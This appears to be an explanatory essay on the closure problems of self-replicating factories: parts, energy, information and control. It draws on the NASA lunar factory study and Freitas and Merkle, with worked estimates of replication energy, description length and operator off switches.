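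Reuse guarantees that the list ends, but the list may be very long. Suppose that a technology has a catalogue of 100,000 kinds of part, and that making each kind requires two others picked at random from the catalogue. A list that starts with 1,000 kinds grows quickly at first, because nearly every required kind is new, then slows and stops at about 80,000. (The final share of the catalogue, x, solves x = 1 − 0.99e<sup>−2x</sup>.) If each kind requires an average of only 0.5 other kinds, the list in the same model stops at just under 2,000, close to the result of the simple formula.

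Real designers use the same few bolts everywhere rather than choosing parts at random, which makes the list shorter than in the model. But m can also rise if the designer deals with the easy parts first, because the equipment for making a microchip contains far more new kinds of part than the equipment for making a bolt. An average taken over a thousand bolts and brackets does not predict this rise.

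Bradley's "one-machine shop" takes standardisation about as far as a paper design can. Its single universal machine has a table that moves in three dimensions and turns about one axis, and a head that can hold a workpiece, a milling cutter or a drill. It cuts its own tools from soft carbon steel, and a simpler machine with a small furnace and a grinding wheel hardens and sharpens them. Bradley thought it conceivable that such a shop could reproduce itself. But the shop still needs power, motors or belts, abrasives, heating for the furnace, and steel rods and plates from outside, and his list is short partly because it leaves these out.

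### A finite set of machines

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), two engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, started from all the machines that exist instead of following the requirements of one factory outwards. *Feasibility* sets out their reasoning.

They began by imagining every machine in the world dismantled. The result would be a finite number of parts, since the world contains a finite number of machines. Many would be identical, and a large number would belong to common categories such as shafts, motors and wiring. Machines differ only in which parts they use, how the parts fit together and what size they are.

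The next premise is that a finite number of parts needs a finite number of machine operations, and fewer operations than parts, because some machines can make more than one kind of part. The number of operations is certainly finite, but it isn't necessarily smaller than the number of parts, since a single bearing ball goes through heading, hardening, grinding and lapping. It is smaller only if many parts share the same operations, which they often do in practice. The fabrication appendix describes a computer-controlled system at Ingersoll-Rand in which six machine tools could make about 500 completely different parts, mostly for hoists and winches. However, the system also had about 500 cutting tools. Some were presumably duplicates, but a list of both machines and cutting tools would still have far more than six entries.

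Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro concluded that the number of machines is finite and smaller than the number of operations. They applied similar reasoning to materials. One process can yield several materials; for example, a plant can extract both silicon and oxygen. Feedstock also comes in a limited number of forms, such as bars, rods and plates.

To establish closure, the argument must also account for the parts of the machines that make all these parts. *Feasibility* points out that the machines that make all other machines are a subset of all machines, so their parts are already in the pile. With this addition the argument works, and it also explains why m must eventually fall to zero. But the set it proves finite is the whole of the world's industry, and the premises don't imply that a closed set could weigh 100 tons or fit in a seed.

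A different argument for closure comes from von Neumann, who proved that a universal constructor, a machine that can build anything describable in terms of a given set of parts, can also build itself. Freitas and Merkle define such a machine as having an indefinitely large supply of those parts, so the proof covers assembly but not fabrication. *Feasibility* claims only that closure in parts *assembly* is certainly possible in theory.

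No one has worked out the smallest possible size of a closed set of physical machines. Von Neumann thought there was a minimum number of parts "below which complication is degenerative", meaning that each machine can build only machines simpler than itself. In 2020, *The Next Evolution* still described production closure as an unsolved problem for physical machines in general. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that the smallest technological system that can reproduce itself is the entire economy. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the industrial economy of 1900 built its own lathes, steam engines and steelworks with far fewer kinds of part than the present one uses. But the post sensibly proposes building a machine that copies itself using as few and as simple inputs from the economy as possible.

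### Factories as an existence proof

The best evidence that parts closure is possible is that it seems to exist already. Freitas and Merkle quote the systems engineer George Friedman, who argued that the factories of the United States, taken together, can clearly produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" But some of their equipment came from abroad, such as machine tools from Germany and Japan. The argument is stronger for the world economy, which has no outside suppliers.

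Freitas and Merkle also cite Ford's River Rouge complex. The plant, begun in 1918, made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines, and moved materials between its shops on about 100 miles of internal railway. Freitas and Merkle don't say how many parts Ford bought from other companies, so they give no count to support their claim of nearly 100% closure for cars.

At least one supporting detail, the rubber from Ford's plantations in Brazil, is doubtful. Ford started planting there only in the late 1920s, leaf blight destroyed much of the crop, and the company gave up the plantations in 1945 after getting very little rubber from them. Most of the rubber in River Rouge's tyres must have come from other suppliers.

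River Rouge shows that a single site can carry out most of the steps from ore to a complicated finished product. But even full closure for cars would not mean that the plant could make its own blast furnaces, rolling mills, presses and locomotives.

The same caution applies to robots that build robots. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would make other robots, with only 100 supervisory staff. The fabrication appendix calls this a giant first step, but says the plant could replicate only when it could make all of its machines and components. Robots are just one kind of machine it would need to make.

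Some critics object that an economy cannot serve as an existence proof because it contains people. They argue that it would soon stop without human reproduction, which no factory carries out. Freitas and Merkle reply that medicine based on nanotechnology might eliminate ageing, in which case an economy of people who never have children could last indefinitely. They also argue that an economy can be self-replicating even if humans control it.

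The reply about ageing is weak, even apart from its reliance on a medicine that doesn't exist. A fixed population of ageless workers could keep one economy going, but replication means building a second economy, which also needs workers. After a few doublings there would not be enough people unless each could run far more machinery than before.

The reply about control is better because it separates making parts from running machines. Freitas and Merkle quote an example from Eric Drexler, a pioneer of molecular nanotechnology. A blacksmith can use a set of tools to make a duplicate set, although the tools do nothing by themselves. The tools are close to parts closure but have no control closure.

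But workers do more than control the machines. They also load them, fit parts together and clear jams. If robots replace the workers, the robots' parts join the list of parts the system must make, and it may no longer be able to make them all. Bradley had this problem with his "factons", mobile robots that would operate the machine shop in place of people. The shop could make most of a facton but not its computer chips and memories. The world economy proves that parts closure is possible for a system with human workers inside its boundary. A system without them has a longer parts list, so this example doesn't prove that it can achieve closure too.

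### Enough parts, fast enough

For full closure, a system must be able to make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. The NASA team called these requirements qualitative, quantitative and throughput closure.

Quantity is easy to confuse with throughput, because a machine that can make one bolt can make a million if it runs for long enough. Quantitative closure fails when something runs out. Suppose a pair of dies lasts for 5,000 bearing balls and the new factory needs 50,000. The parent factory then has to make ten pairs of dies. If it has only enough tool steel for six, it can't finish the copy, even though it can make every kind of part the copy needs.

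Throughput closure depends on a deadline, which for the lunar factory was one year. The fabrication appendix assumes that the average part weighs 0.1 kilograms, so the 100-ton seed has about a million parts, in roughly 1,000 kinds. A single casting robot makes the moulds. Its casting bay covers one square metre, but only a tenth of that is usable, which leaves room for about 100 parts at a time. A million parts therefore take 10,000 casting cycles. To finish in a year, the robot must complete each cycle in about 52 minutes, or roughly 30 seconds per part.

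Plaster normally sets in six to eight minutes. According to the appendix, adding lime can extend this to between one and two hours, which would give the robot time to carve moulds for which it has no pattern. If the robot needs this slower plaster for most of its work and each cycle takes two hours, 10,000 cycles take 20,000 hours, or about 2.3 years, and throughput closure fails. The factory still has qualitative closure, because the robot can make every mould, and it has quantitative closure if there is enough metal for all the parts and the factory recycles its plaster.

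The team chose the one-year deadline as a trial figure, but machine wear also sets a physical deadline. If the casting robot lasts two years and the factory can't spare the capacity to replace it, the factory will break down before it has finished its first copy.

The obvious remedy is to add casting robots. At two hours per cycle, each one can make moulds for about 438,000 parts a year, so two would be too few and three could handle 1.31 million. But the factory's copy needs the additional robots too. If each robot and its bay together weigh 1.5 tons (a figure chosen for illustration), two more add 30,000 parts and raise the total to 1.03 million, which three robots can still handle. In general, adding a machine to improve throughput helps only if it can make more parts in the time available than it adds to the total.

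### The closure design procedure

Engineers usually specify what a factory will produce, then design the factory to produce it. This doesn't work for a self-replicating factory, because the product is the factory, and every change to the design changes the specification. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 3* remarks that self-replicating machines "defy standard design methodologies". Freitas and Merkle compare the problem to writing a sentence that correctly states how many times it contains each letter of the alphabet. Changing "ten" to "eleven" adds two e's, so the count of e's has to change, and the word for the new count may also contain different letters. People find such sentences by trial and correction, often with a computer.

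The NASA team's procedure also works by trial and correction. The printed chapter, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), lists eleven kinds of task for the designer to check: assembling machines, assembling subassemblies, making parts, extracting materials, mining minerals, transport, inspection, storage, repair, computer control, and power. For each task, the designer asks whether the system can do all of it, do enough, and do it fast enough, for a total of 33 questions.

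When the answer is yes, the designer goes on to the next question. If something is missing or there isn't enough of it, the designer adds machines. If the system is too slow, the designer either allows more time for replication or redesigns the machine responsible. The designer adds any new machine to the list of components and asks the questions again for the larger system, since the new machine may have created other gaps.

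For the ball bearing, the designer might first find that the factory can't make the balls, and add a grinder. On the next pass the grinder's wheels are missing, so the designer adds a mill for the abrasive and a kiln to bond it. The mill needs a motor, which the factory already makes, and the kiln needs a lining, which the furnaces already use. Nothing new is missing, so qualitative closure is restored. The designer then checks whether the kiln can make enough wheels before the grinder runs out. The list of gaps gets shorter on each pass where m is below 1, and the procedure never finishes if m stays at 1 or above.

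After reaching closure, the designer goes through the cycle again to remove overclosure. *Feasibility* mentions overclosure only in passing, but the term evidently refers to capacity that the system does not need in order to replicate. A procedure that fixes gaps by adding machines tends to produce overclosure. An early version of the design might include a special drill for one bracket, and a later version might add a milling machine that can also drill the bracket. The system would then no longer need the special drill but would still have to copy it in every generation, along with any tools that only the drill needs.

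Removing a machine can also reopen a gap, so the designer has to repeat the checks after every removal. For example, the special drill might have been the only machine that could make the deep holes in the milling machine's frame. Some surplus capacity has to stay because machines come in whole numbers. The three casting robots in the example above can make about 280,000 more parts a year than needed, but two robots would not be enough.

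The procedure normally fills a gap by adding a new machine, which is often not the best solution. Replacing the ball bearings with bushings removes the gap without adding anything. *Feasibility* recommends such substitutions, along with a limited number of standard parts and operations, but leaves the choice to the designer's judgement. The team described the procedure as workable in theory but cumbersome, and hoped that someone would find a more elegant one. Freitas and Merkle point to a later method by the engineer Nam Suh, which lists a design's features and their functions in a matrix so that a designer can look for functions that no feature provides.

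Any such method needs a complete parts list. The NASA team did not have one for the lunar factory, so they could describe the procedure but not complete it.

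## Energy closure

A self-replicating system has energy closure only if it meets three requirements, which are easy to confuse. It must have enough power to run its machines. It must have that power in the forms its processes need, such as electricity, high-temperature heat and chemical reductants (substances that remove the oxygen from ores). It must also be able to build the power plant for its copy.

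A nuclear reactor shipped from Earth could run a lunar factory for years, but the factory's copy would have no power unless the factory could build another reactor. According to *Feasibility*, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro rejected nuclear power for their lunar factory partly because a reactor would be difficult to replicate, which left them with solar energy.

### Power in the right form

A steelworks with unlimited electricity may still be unable to make steel from ore. In the blast-furnace route, coal supplies 70–80% of the energy and electricity 10–15%, according to *Energy use in the steel industry* by worldsteel, the industry's trade association. Most of the coal enters the furnace as coke, which strips the oxygen from the ore, provides heat at around 1,700°C and supports the material above it. Furnaces that melt scrap get 50–70% of their energy from electricity, because scrap is already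 metal.

Aluminium smelters run on electricity, but *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025* (Hasanbeigi and Springer, 2025) also counts the fuel that refineries burn to make alumina and the carbon anodes that smelting consumes. A smelter that runs out of anodes stops, however much electricity it has. Anodes and coke are materials as well as energy inputs, so supplying them is also a problem of material closure. The problem is serious on the Moon, where carbon makes up about 0.01% of mare soil.

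Electricity is a good starting point because a factory can convert it into other forms of energy. Electricity can heat a furnace, or split water to produce hydrogen, which can replace coke as a reductant. But each conversion loses some energy and needs equipment that the factory must also be able to build.

Freitas and Merkle describe a 1995 proposal by Lackner and Wendt that relies on such conversions. A colony of small robots, called auxons, would turn desert soil into solar panels and more auxons. Electric ovens would reach up to 2,300°C, hot enough for carbon to remove oxygen from the soil's minerals. All the process chemicals would consist of the ten most common elements in the soil, so the colony would not need to import reductants. Lackner and Wendt admitted that hydrogen could easily leak from the equipment at 1,800°C, and Freitas and Merkle add that the leaked hydrogen might explode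 in air.

Sunlight can also supply heat directly. The paving robots of NASA's lunar factory melt soil with focused sunlight, so the solar canopy doesn't have to supply that heat.

The solar canopy produces no power during the lunar night, which lasts about two weeks. *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, an appendix to the NASA study, lists batteries, flywheels, nuclear plants and transmission from orbit as possible remedies, but the team did not explore them in depth. In the basic design, the factory goes on standby every night, so one year of operation takes two calendar years.

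Even on standby, the factory could need a lot of energy storage. The central computer draws 37 kilowatts, so running it through a 354-hour night would take about 13,100 kilowatt-hours. Lithium-ion batteries that hold 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram would weigh 65 tons, nearly two-thirds as much as the whole seed. The factory would have to shut down almost completely or store energy in some lighter way.

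### The limit on growth

Suppose that a system has p watts available for construction per kilogram of its own mass, and that each new kilogram takes e joules to make. A system of mass M then has pM watts and can add at most pM/e kilograms per second. Dividing by M gives the limit on its fractional growth rate:

growth rate ≤ p / e

The lunar seed has a nominal power of 1.7 megawatts and a mass of 100 tons, so p is 17 watts per kilogram. This treats all of its power as available for construction, so e has to include the energy for computers, transport and everything else. Over a working year of about 31.5 million seconds, 17 watts provide 536 megajoules (MJ), so the seed can replicate in that time only if the average kilogram takes no more than this to make. The team's power range of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts gives limits of about 150 to 3,600 MJ per kilogram.

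Most of the uncertainty comes from the chemical processing sector, which needs between 0.38 and 11 megawatts. If the extraction ratio is 40, the factory processes 4,000 tons of soil a year, and the sector uses between 3 and 87 MJ per kilogram of soil. The extraction ratio affects e because a machine that requires more soil also requires more energy. Lackner and Wendt restricted the auxons to common elements for this reason.

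Freitas and Merkle call e the "specific energy for replication" and estimate it at 48 MJ per kilogram for the bacterium *E. coli*, about a eleventh of the lunar seed's nominal figure. At its fastest, *E. coli* divides roughly every 20 minutes, which takes about 40,000 watts per kilogram, more than 2,000 times what the seed has. The bacterium replicates so quickly mainly because it has far more power for its mass. (It gets this power from sugar, however, and some plant had to make the sugar.)

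Larger organisms generally use less power per kilogram and take longer to replicate, but e stays about the same. Freitas and Merkle observe that the lunar factory, the auxons and Freitas's space probe lie close to a trend in which replication time rises with the fourth root of mass. This is weak evidence about real machines, because the lunar factory's one-year replication time was a trial figure.

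### The energy cost of a kilogram

Steelmakers used an average of 21 MJ per kilogram of steel in 2024, according to worldsteel. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Iron and steel* gives 24 MJ per kilogram for the blast-furnace route in 2023. According to the World Economic Forum, producing aluminium from ore takes around 70 MJ per kilogram, and recycling it takes 5% of that.

The energy needed to make solar panels is usually expressed as the energy payback time, the time a power plant takes to generate as much energy as it took to make. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, put it at about one year, depending on location, for systems that last about 20 years. Philipps and Warmuth (2025), in the previous year's edition, give assumptions that allow a rough estimate of the energy needed per kilogram. A square metre of panel with an efficiency of 19.9%, in a place that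 receives 1,700 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year, produces about 249 kilowatt-hours of electricity after losses. A power station with an efficiency of 35% would burn 711 kilowatt-hours of fuel to produce that much. If the payback time is one year, making the square metre of panel also took about 711 kilowatt-hours, or 2,560 MJ. It weighs 11.6 kilograms, so making it took about 220 MJ per kilogram.

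| Material or system | MJ per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Recycled aluminium | 3.5 |
| Steel, world average | 21 |
| Steel from ore, blast furnace | 24 |
| Aluminium from ore | 70 |
| Solar panels | about 220 |
| Lunar seed, nominal | 536 |

(Industry statistics do not all count electricity in the same way, so the comparison is only approximate.)

The example machine from the discussion of material closure was 70% iron and 20% aluminium. At terrestrial rates, producing these metals would take about 31 MJ per kilogram of machine, or 6% of the seed's energy budget. This excludes the energy needed to turn the metal into finished parts, and the terrestrial rates assume rich ores. At an extraction ratio of 40, the lunar factory has only about 13 MJ for each kilogram of soil, even if it uses no energy for fabrication or assembly.

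The next table shows how an error in e changes the replication time if the seed's power stays at 1.7 megawatts.

| MJ per kilogram | Working years | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 536 | 1 | 2 |
| 3,600 | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| 5,360 | 10 | 20 |

If replication takes ten times more energy than estimated, a two-year replication time becomes twenty years, and by then many of the original machines may have worn out. If it takes only a tenth of the estimate, there might be no benefit. The energy supply would then allow a copy in about five weeks of working time, but the casting robot would still need a full working year to make moulds for a million parts. The ratio p/e is only an upper limit on the replication rate, since some other part of the factory may be slower.

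### Payback time and growth

If a system gets all of its power from solar panels, its growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the panels' energy payback time. If that time is one year, the system can grow by at most 100% a year, even if the rest of its machinery takes no energy to make. If the other machinery takes as much energy to make as the panels, the limit falls to 50%. Replacing panels that last 20 years would use up roughly another five percentage points.

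The one-year figure may also be too optimistic for a closed system, because it is based on each kilowatt-hour of solar electricity saving nearly three kilowatt-hours of fuel at power stations. A factory that runs entirely on solar electricity has no such fuel to save. The payback time would still be one year if making the panels took only electricity, but about 2.9 years if it took only heat from fuel and the factory had to replace that heat with the same amount of electricity. Real panel production uses both, so the payback time would be between these two figures.

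Lackner and Wendt expected the auxons to double in number every three to six months, which is very fast by this standard. With a one-year energy payback, a system that puts each new panel to work immediately needs at least 8.3 months to double. A desert gets more sun than most places, but to double in six months the panels would need nearly 40% more sun than the one-year figure assumes, even if no energy went to making robots and ovens. The auxons would therefore need panels that take less energy to make. This may be possible, since Philipps and Warmuth report that glass makes up about two-thirds of a panel's mass, and a colony that doubles twice a year has less need for panels that last decades.

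### The copy's power plant

NASA's lunar factory builds its own solar canopy as it grows. The canopy delivers about 150 watts per square metre, or 1.7 megawatts over the factory's 120-metre-wide disk. Each new section of floor gets its own section of canopy, so the factory's power increases in proportion to its floor area. Freitas and Zachary calculated that a factory expanded a thousandfold would have about 2 gigawatts.

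This arrangement forces the factory to spread out. The seed can have only 8.8 kilograms of equipment per square metre of floor, so one-ton machines would stand about 12 metres apart. If the seed needed 11.5 megawatts, the disk would have to be about 310 metres across, and at the same mass per watt, its canopy would grow from 22 tons to 149 tons. But the team's upper estimate for the mass of the whole seed, 146 tons, still includes only 22 tons of canopy, so it is inconsistent with the upper estimate for power.

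Adding more canopy wouldn't solve this problem. A kilogram of canopy produces about 77 watts, or 2,440 MJ in a working year. If every kilogram of the factory took 3,600 MJ to make, even a factory made entirely of canopy would need about 18 months of working time to copy itself. Replication in one working year is possible only if the energy actually needed per kilogram is well below the top of NASA's range.

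The canopy also has to be light. It weighs less than 2 kilograms per square metre, about a sixth as much as an ordinary panel on Earth. The team adapted its figures from designs for use in space. If the canopy were as heavy as ordinary panels, it would weigh 131 tons. Without the glass and aluminium frame, it would weigh about 26 tons, close to the team's figure. Leaving these out seems reasonable on the Moon, which has no rain or hail, although according to the appendix the canopy would not protect its cells from degradation.

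Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's design instead uses a central field of solar panels, with cables to the factories. The field is much larger, covering tens of square kilometres and producing tens of gigawatts. Each factory makes enough panels to power its copies, and a transport system collects them along with the factory's other products for assembly at the field. In one plan, every factory that replicates builds three copies, so it must also make three factories' worth of panels. At night, generators could burn aluminium, magnesium or calcium in oxygen. The factories would make this fuel during the day with surplus power.

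Both designs can have energy closure, but their system boundaries differ. A factory with a canopy can send a seed to a distant site, where the seed can run on its own. A factory in the central design needs the field and its cables, so the boundary has to include them.

A factory that runs on an inherited grid may have plenty of power, in every form it needs, without energy closure. It can even grow faster at first. Without the 22-ton canopy, the lunar seed would have only 78 tons to copy, which at the same output would take a little over nine months of working time instead of a year. But a grid with one gigawatt to spare could power only 588 factories at 1.7 megawatts each. A population that starts with one factory and doubles every year would reach 512 after nine years, and the grid could not support a tenth doubling.

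The factories could then try to build their own power supply. Replacing one gigawatt of continuous power with ordinary solar panels on Earth would take about 400,000 tons of panels, not counting storage for the night. If each of the 588 factories makes 100 tons a year, making the panels would use their entire output for about seven years. They would need to be able to make solar cells, and to start well before the old power stations failed.

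## Information closure and control closure

A self-replicating factory needs information and control as well as materials, parts and power. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* treats information and control as a single requirement, but either can fail without the other. Information closure includes knowing the right furnace temperature for each alloy, while control closure includes detecting that the furnace is overheating and turning it down. A later engineering paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, keeps the NASA scheme and calls for nearly 100% closure in matter, energy and information, but doesn't list control separately.

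The ribosome in a living cell is an example of control without information. It makes proteins by joining amino acids together without supervision, but messenger molecules from the nucleus determine the order of the amino acids. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a "broadcast architecture", in which replicating machines carry no blueprints and follow instructions from a central source. They cite an experiment in which blocking one type of messenger cut production of one protein by 98%. If all the messages stop, the cell stops replicating, although its ribosomes still work.

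A chromosome in a test tube is the opposite case, a full set of instructions with nothing to carry them out. A lunar factory with perfect files and no operator would be in the same position. The biologist Sydney Brenner credited von Neumann with showing that a description is separate from the constructor that executes it. In a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, Brenner adds that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger got this wrong in 1944, when he described chromosomes as both the architect's plan and the builder's craft.

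### The length of the description

The NASA team estimated the computing needs of the 100-ton seed in two columns. The processor column gives 15.5 to 15.8 billion "bits to operate", and the memory column gives 272 billion "bits to describe". Only the memory column estimates the length of a description, which at 34 gigabytes fits on a cheap memory card. The processor figure, about 2 gigabytes, seems to be the working capacity that the central computer needs to run every subsystem at once, because the entry for that computer is the sum of the others.

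| Item | Billions of bits to describe |
|---|---|
| Fabrication sector | 100 |
| Orbital map of the site | 100 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 40 |
| Central computer | 16 |
| Assembly robots | 10 |
| Everything else | about 6 |

Most of the entries are round powers of ten, so the total is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The team thought it was probably a considerable overestimate.

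More than a third of the total is a map of the landing area at a resolution of one metre, not a description of the factory. The factory can reuse its design for a casting robot in every copy, but a copy at a distant site needs a different map. Either somebody has to survey the new site from orbit or the factory's robots have to survey it on the ground. The seed's robots already do some of this after landing, when they check the orbital map against the terrain to help the computer choose the exact building site. A factory can therefore copy all its files perfectly and still lack information closure, because the files don't contain all the information the copy needs.

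This gap may be fairly easy to close. The seed needs a map of a large target area because it might come down anywhere within it. At an illustrative ten bits per square metre, 100 billion bits would cover 10,000 square kilometres. A copy built next to the seed would need a map of perhaps one square kilometre, or 10 million bits.

Freitas and Merkle collected description sizes for other replicators and found that many need less than a megabit. Penrose's wooden blocks, for example, have a total of 26 corners. Each corner needs two coordinates of 7 bits each for 1% accuracy, so the full description takes 364 bits. Their table also includes the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, whose genome has 580,000 base pairs at two bits each.

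| Replicator | Bits |
|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks | 364 |
| Golay's machine, with parts from bins | 1,500 |
| *Mycoplasma genitalium* | 1.2 million |
| Human genome | just under 10 billion |
| NASA's lunar seed | 272 billion |

The numbers are small partly because each system's surroundings supply some of what it needs to replicate. The 364 bits describe the shape of the blocks but not how to make wood or shake the channel. *M. genitalium* is a parasite and relies on its host for several functions that a free-living bacterium would have to perform itself.

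The human figure is small for a different reason. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a list of every atom in a human body would take about 10<sup>29</sup> bits, some 19 orders of magnitude more than the genome. They treat this gap as a measure of the body's redundancy. But part of the gap surely exists because the fertilised egg already has machinery that can read the genome and act on it. The length of any description depends on what its reader can already do. "Harden at 800°C" is enough for a factory that has a furnace, a thermometer and a program for using both, but without them the instruction would also have to describe how to make all three.

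The difficulty in achieving information closure is making sure the 34 gigabytes are complete and correct. Storing that much data has not been an obstacle for decades.

### What computer viruses prove

In the closure section of their book, Freitas and Merkle argue that computer viruses already prove that full information closure is possible for artificial replicators, since tens of thousands of kinds copy themselves with no outside help. They use "information closure" in the NASA team's broad sense, which includes control.

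A computer virus copies itself by calling the operating system to open a file and write the virus's bytes to it, then arranging for the copy to run later. The host does everything else. The operating system finds free space on the disk, the drive's electronics turn the bytes into patterns of magnetism or charge, and the processor executes each instruction. The virus contains no information about how to do any of this, and it controls these processes only by requesting their results.

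The argument still fails if the system boundary is moved. If the boundary encloses only the virus, the virus has a complete description of itself, but the computer is part of its *Rahmen*, the environment that it needs and did not make. Including the computer means that a full copy requires a second computer, which no virus can build.

Freitas and Merkle also discuss a measure that divides the length of the replicator's description by the average length of the descriptions of its parts. A low ratio is meant to show that most of the information is in the surroundings, and a high ratio that most of it is in the replicator's own organisation. A 10-kilobyte computer virus consists of 80,000 one-bit parts, so its ratio is about 80,000, which is high even though the host does nearly all the work of replication. The measure fails here because it compares the product with its parts and ignores what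 puts the parts together. Freitas and Merkle mention a suggestion by Hiroki Sayama, who studies artificial life, that the complexity of the product relative to its parts and the source of the work are two nearly independent dimensions. Judged by how much of the work it does itself, a computer virus belongs at the easy end of the range, next to biological viruses.

Computer viruses show that an artificial object can carry a complete description of itself and pass it on without an operator, and that its copies can do the same. Von Neumann had shown that this was logically possible, and viruses do it in practice, over many generations and despite people's efforts to stop them. They don't show that anyone can write down all the information a steelworks requires.

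The gut bacterium *E. coli* shows that a small physical system can hold and use all the information it needs to replicate. It can live on sugar and a few mineral salts, and its genome of roughly 9 million bits includes the instructions for making its own ribosomes, enzymes and membranes. It also runs all the chemistry itself. Because it evolved rather than being designed, it does not prove that engineers could build such a system.

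### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Factories depend on information that is missing from their documents, including skills such as a welder's sense of when a joint is hot enough. They also depend on details that nobody has identified, because the process works and no one has had a reason to ask why.

The best-documented case involves a classified material, code-named Fogbank, in the American W76 nuclear warhead. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989. The government needed more when it later decided to refurbish the warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The resulting problems delayed the programme by at least a year and cost $69 million.

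The loss of records and staff explains only part of the trouble. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's own account, also from 2009, engineers reconstructed the process in a new facility, but the product wasn't good enough. They eventually traced the fault to a raw material that had originally contained an impurity the process needed, which a modern cleaning step removed. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so engineers might still have missed it even with perfect records and help from all the retired staff.

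Automation would solve only part of this problem. A robot has no skills beyond its hardware and software, and the factory can copy the software exactly, so a skill like the welder's sense of heat would be preserved. But copying software wouldn't have helped with Fogbank, where the missing knowledge was about a property of the feedstock that nobody had measured.

A lunar factory could easily have the same problem. Its engineers would tune each process on soil from one site, perhaps with a trace element that happens to make the castings less brittle. A copy a few hundred kilometres away would run the same program on slightly different soil and get worse castings. Inspecting the files would not reveal the problem. The only reliable test is to have the copy make everything again with its own materials. This is another reason to run the NASA team's Fertility Test, and to run it away from the parent's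 site.

### Three levels of control

*Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982), by a member of the group that had designed one of the lunar factories, gives the most detailed treatment of control. It proposes three control systems, called autonomous, external and intelligent. The names are a little misleading. "Autonomous" control is automatic regulation of the factory's interior, and "external" control deals with the factory's surroundings, not outside operators. Von Tiesenhausen took many of his ideas from a book on the evolution of the mind, and the three systems correspond fairly well to reflexes, instincts and thought.

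The autonomous system contains a model of the whole factory in its normal state. It continuously compares incoming signals with the model and, when they differ, applies a stored remedy until they match. For example, it reduces the power to a furnace that is running hot. It also tracks every movement of materials. Von Tiesenhausen thought this system might be enough on its own in a completely known and unchanging environment.

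The external system handles events that come from outside, such as a boulder in the path of a mining robot. These events can vary without limit, so the system sorts them into a limited number of standard situations and has one prepared response for each. It needs to recognise that an object is a boulder, but can ignore how it differs from other boulders. It also ignores any signal below a set threshold, because reacting to every signal would keep the factory from doing its work. During an emergency, it raises the thresholds for everything else. Some of its memory starts empty so that it can learn a few responses of its own.

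The intelligent system is for situations that no one foresaw. It would learn, reason, solve problems and take actions that were not in any program. Von Tiesenhausen considered it optional. He expected the other two systems to suffice for most applications, and wanted the intelligent system only at the top of the organisation, where it could coordinate the external system but would have no access to the autonomous one. (The reason was to keep it from interfering with vital functions, much as a person cannot decide to stop their own heart.)

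Von Tiesenhausen's confidence in the two simpler systems seems too high for a factory that replicates. The autonomous system's model is fixed for one configuration of the factory, but a growing factory changes its configuration every time it adds a machine. The external system can respond properly only to kinds of events that its designers anticipated or that it has encountered before, and each new site is likely to produce new kinds. Von Tiesenhausen did say that the control systems must be able to adjust when the factory converts one kind of equipment into another, but he did not explain how a fixed model would do so.

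In the report's design, the first factory carries the plan for the entire field of factories, including the final layout and the products each will make. When it replicates, it gives the copies only the programs for their own subordinate roles and keeps the supervisory program. The copies can run and build more of their own kind, but they cannot found a new field elsewhere. Some also depend on the higher level to reprogram them if copying errors occur. The field as a whole may therefore have information closure even though most of its factories do not. This arrangement saves memory, which was expensive in 1982, but losing one factory could leave hundreds of others without a plan.

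Von Tiesenhausen called the work a very first approach. He ended it with a list of open questions, including how much humans would need to intervene at each level, at what points and in what form.

### From teleoperation to autonomy

The NASA team considered several ways to divide the work between people and machines. At one extreme, workers on Earth operate the machines directly and the computer on the Moon only relays their commands. In an intermediate arrangement, the computer handles routine work and people supervise. People could also live in the factory and help it reproduce. The team concentrated on the fully autonomous version because it was the hardest and another part of the study had already covered remote operation.

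Direct teleoperation of a lunar factory is possible but awkward because radio signals take about 1.3 seconds to travel each way. A part that slips from a gripper a metre above the lunar floor lands after 1.1 seconds, before the image of it slipping reaches Earth, so the operator can only send a robot to pick it up afterwards. On Mars, where the delay is between 3 and 22 minutes each way, the robot would have to do nearly everything for itself between commands.

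Teleoperation also takes a lot of people. The NASA team said one reason the agency wanted more automation was that even a single robot space probe needed a large team of technicians. The number of operators would have to double whenever the number of factories did. Metzger's 2016 proposal for bootstrapping space industry therefore moves from teleoperation to autonomy over several generations of machines.

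Freitas and Zachary wanted a factory that people on Earth could reprogram to make different products, and whose successors they could redesign by remote control. Such a factory can still have control closure, as long as it can keep replicating when the instructions from Earth stop.

The same reasoning applies to off switches. The NASA team specified in *Feasibility* that outsiders could override the factory's command functions at any time. This is compatible with control closure because the factory runs until someone intervenes. Freitas and Merkle describe a stricter rule from televised robot combat, under which a robot must cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its radio signal. A replicator built to that rule would have no control closure, however sophisticated its software, because it could not act without a continuous outside signal. They also mention replicators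 that carry their own instructions in encrypted form and need an outside key to read them. Such a system doesn't have information closure until it has the key.

Freitas and Merkle regard such gaps as a safety measure, since whoever controls the missing input can stop replication. For the same reason, they prefer a single central source of control for artificial replicators, even though several local controllers would cope better with damage.

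It is right to count a human-operated economy as self-replicating when the question is about hardware. How much mass to launch, and whether a set of machines can make all its own parts, don't depend on whether the operators are humans or robots, as long as the parts list includes the robots. But this is the wrong test for predicting what happens if the operators leave or lose contact. It is also little help in estimating how fast the system can grow, since a factory can double in a year and its trained workforce probably can't.

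### Faults

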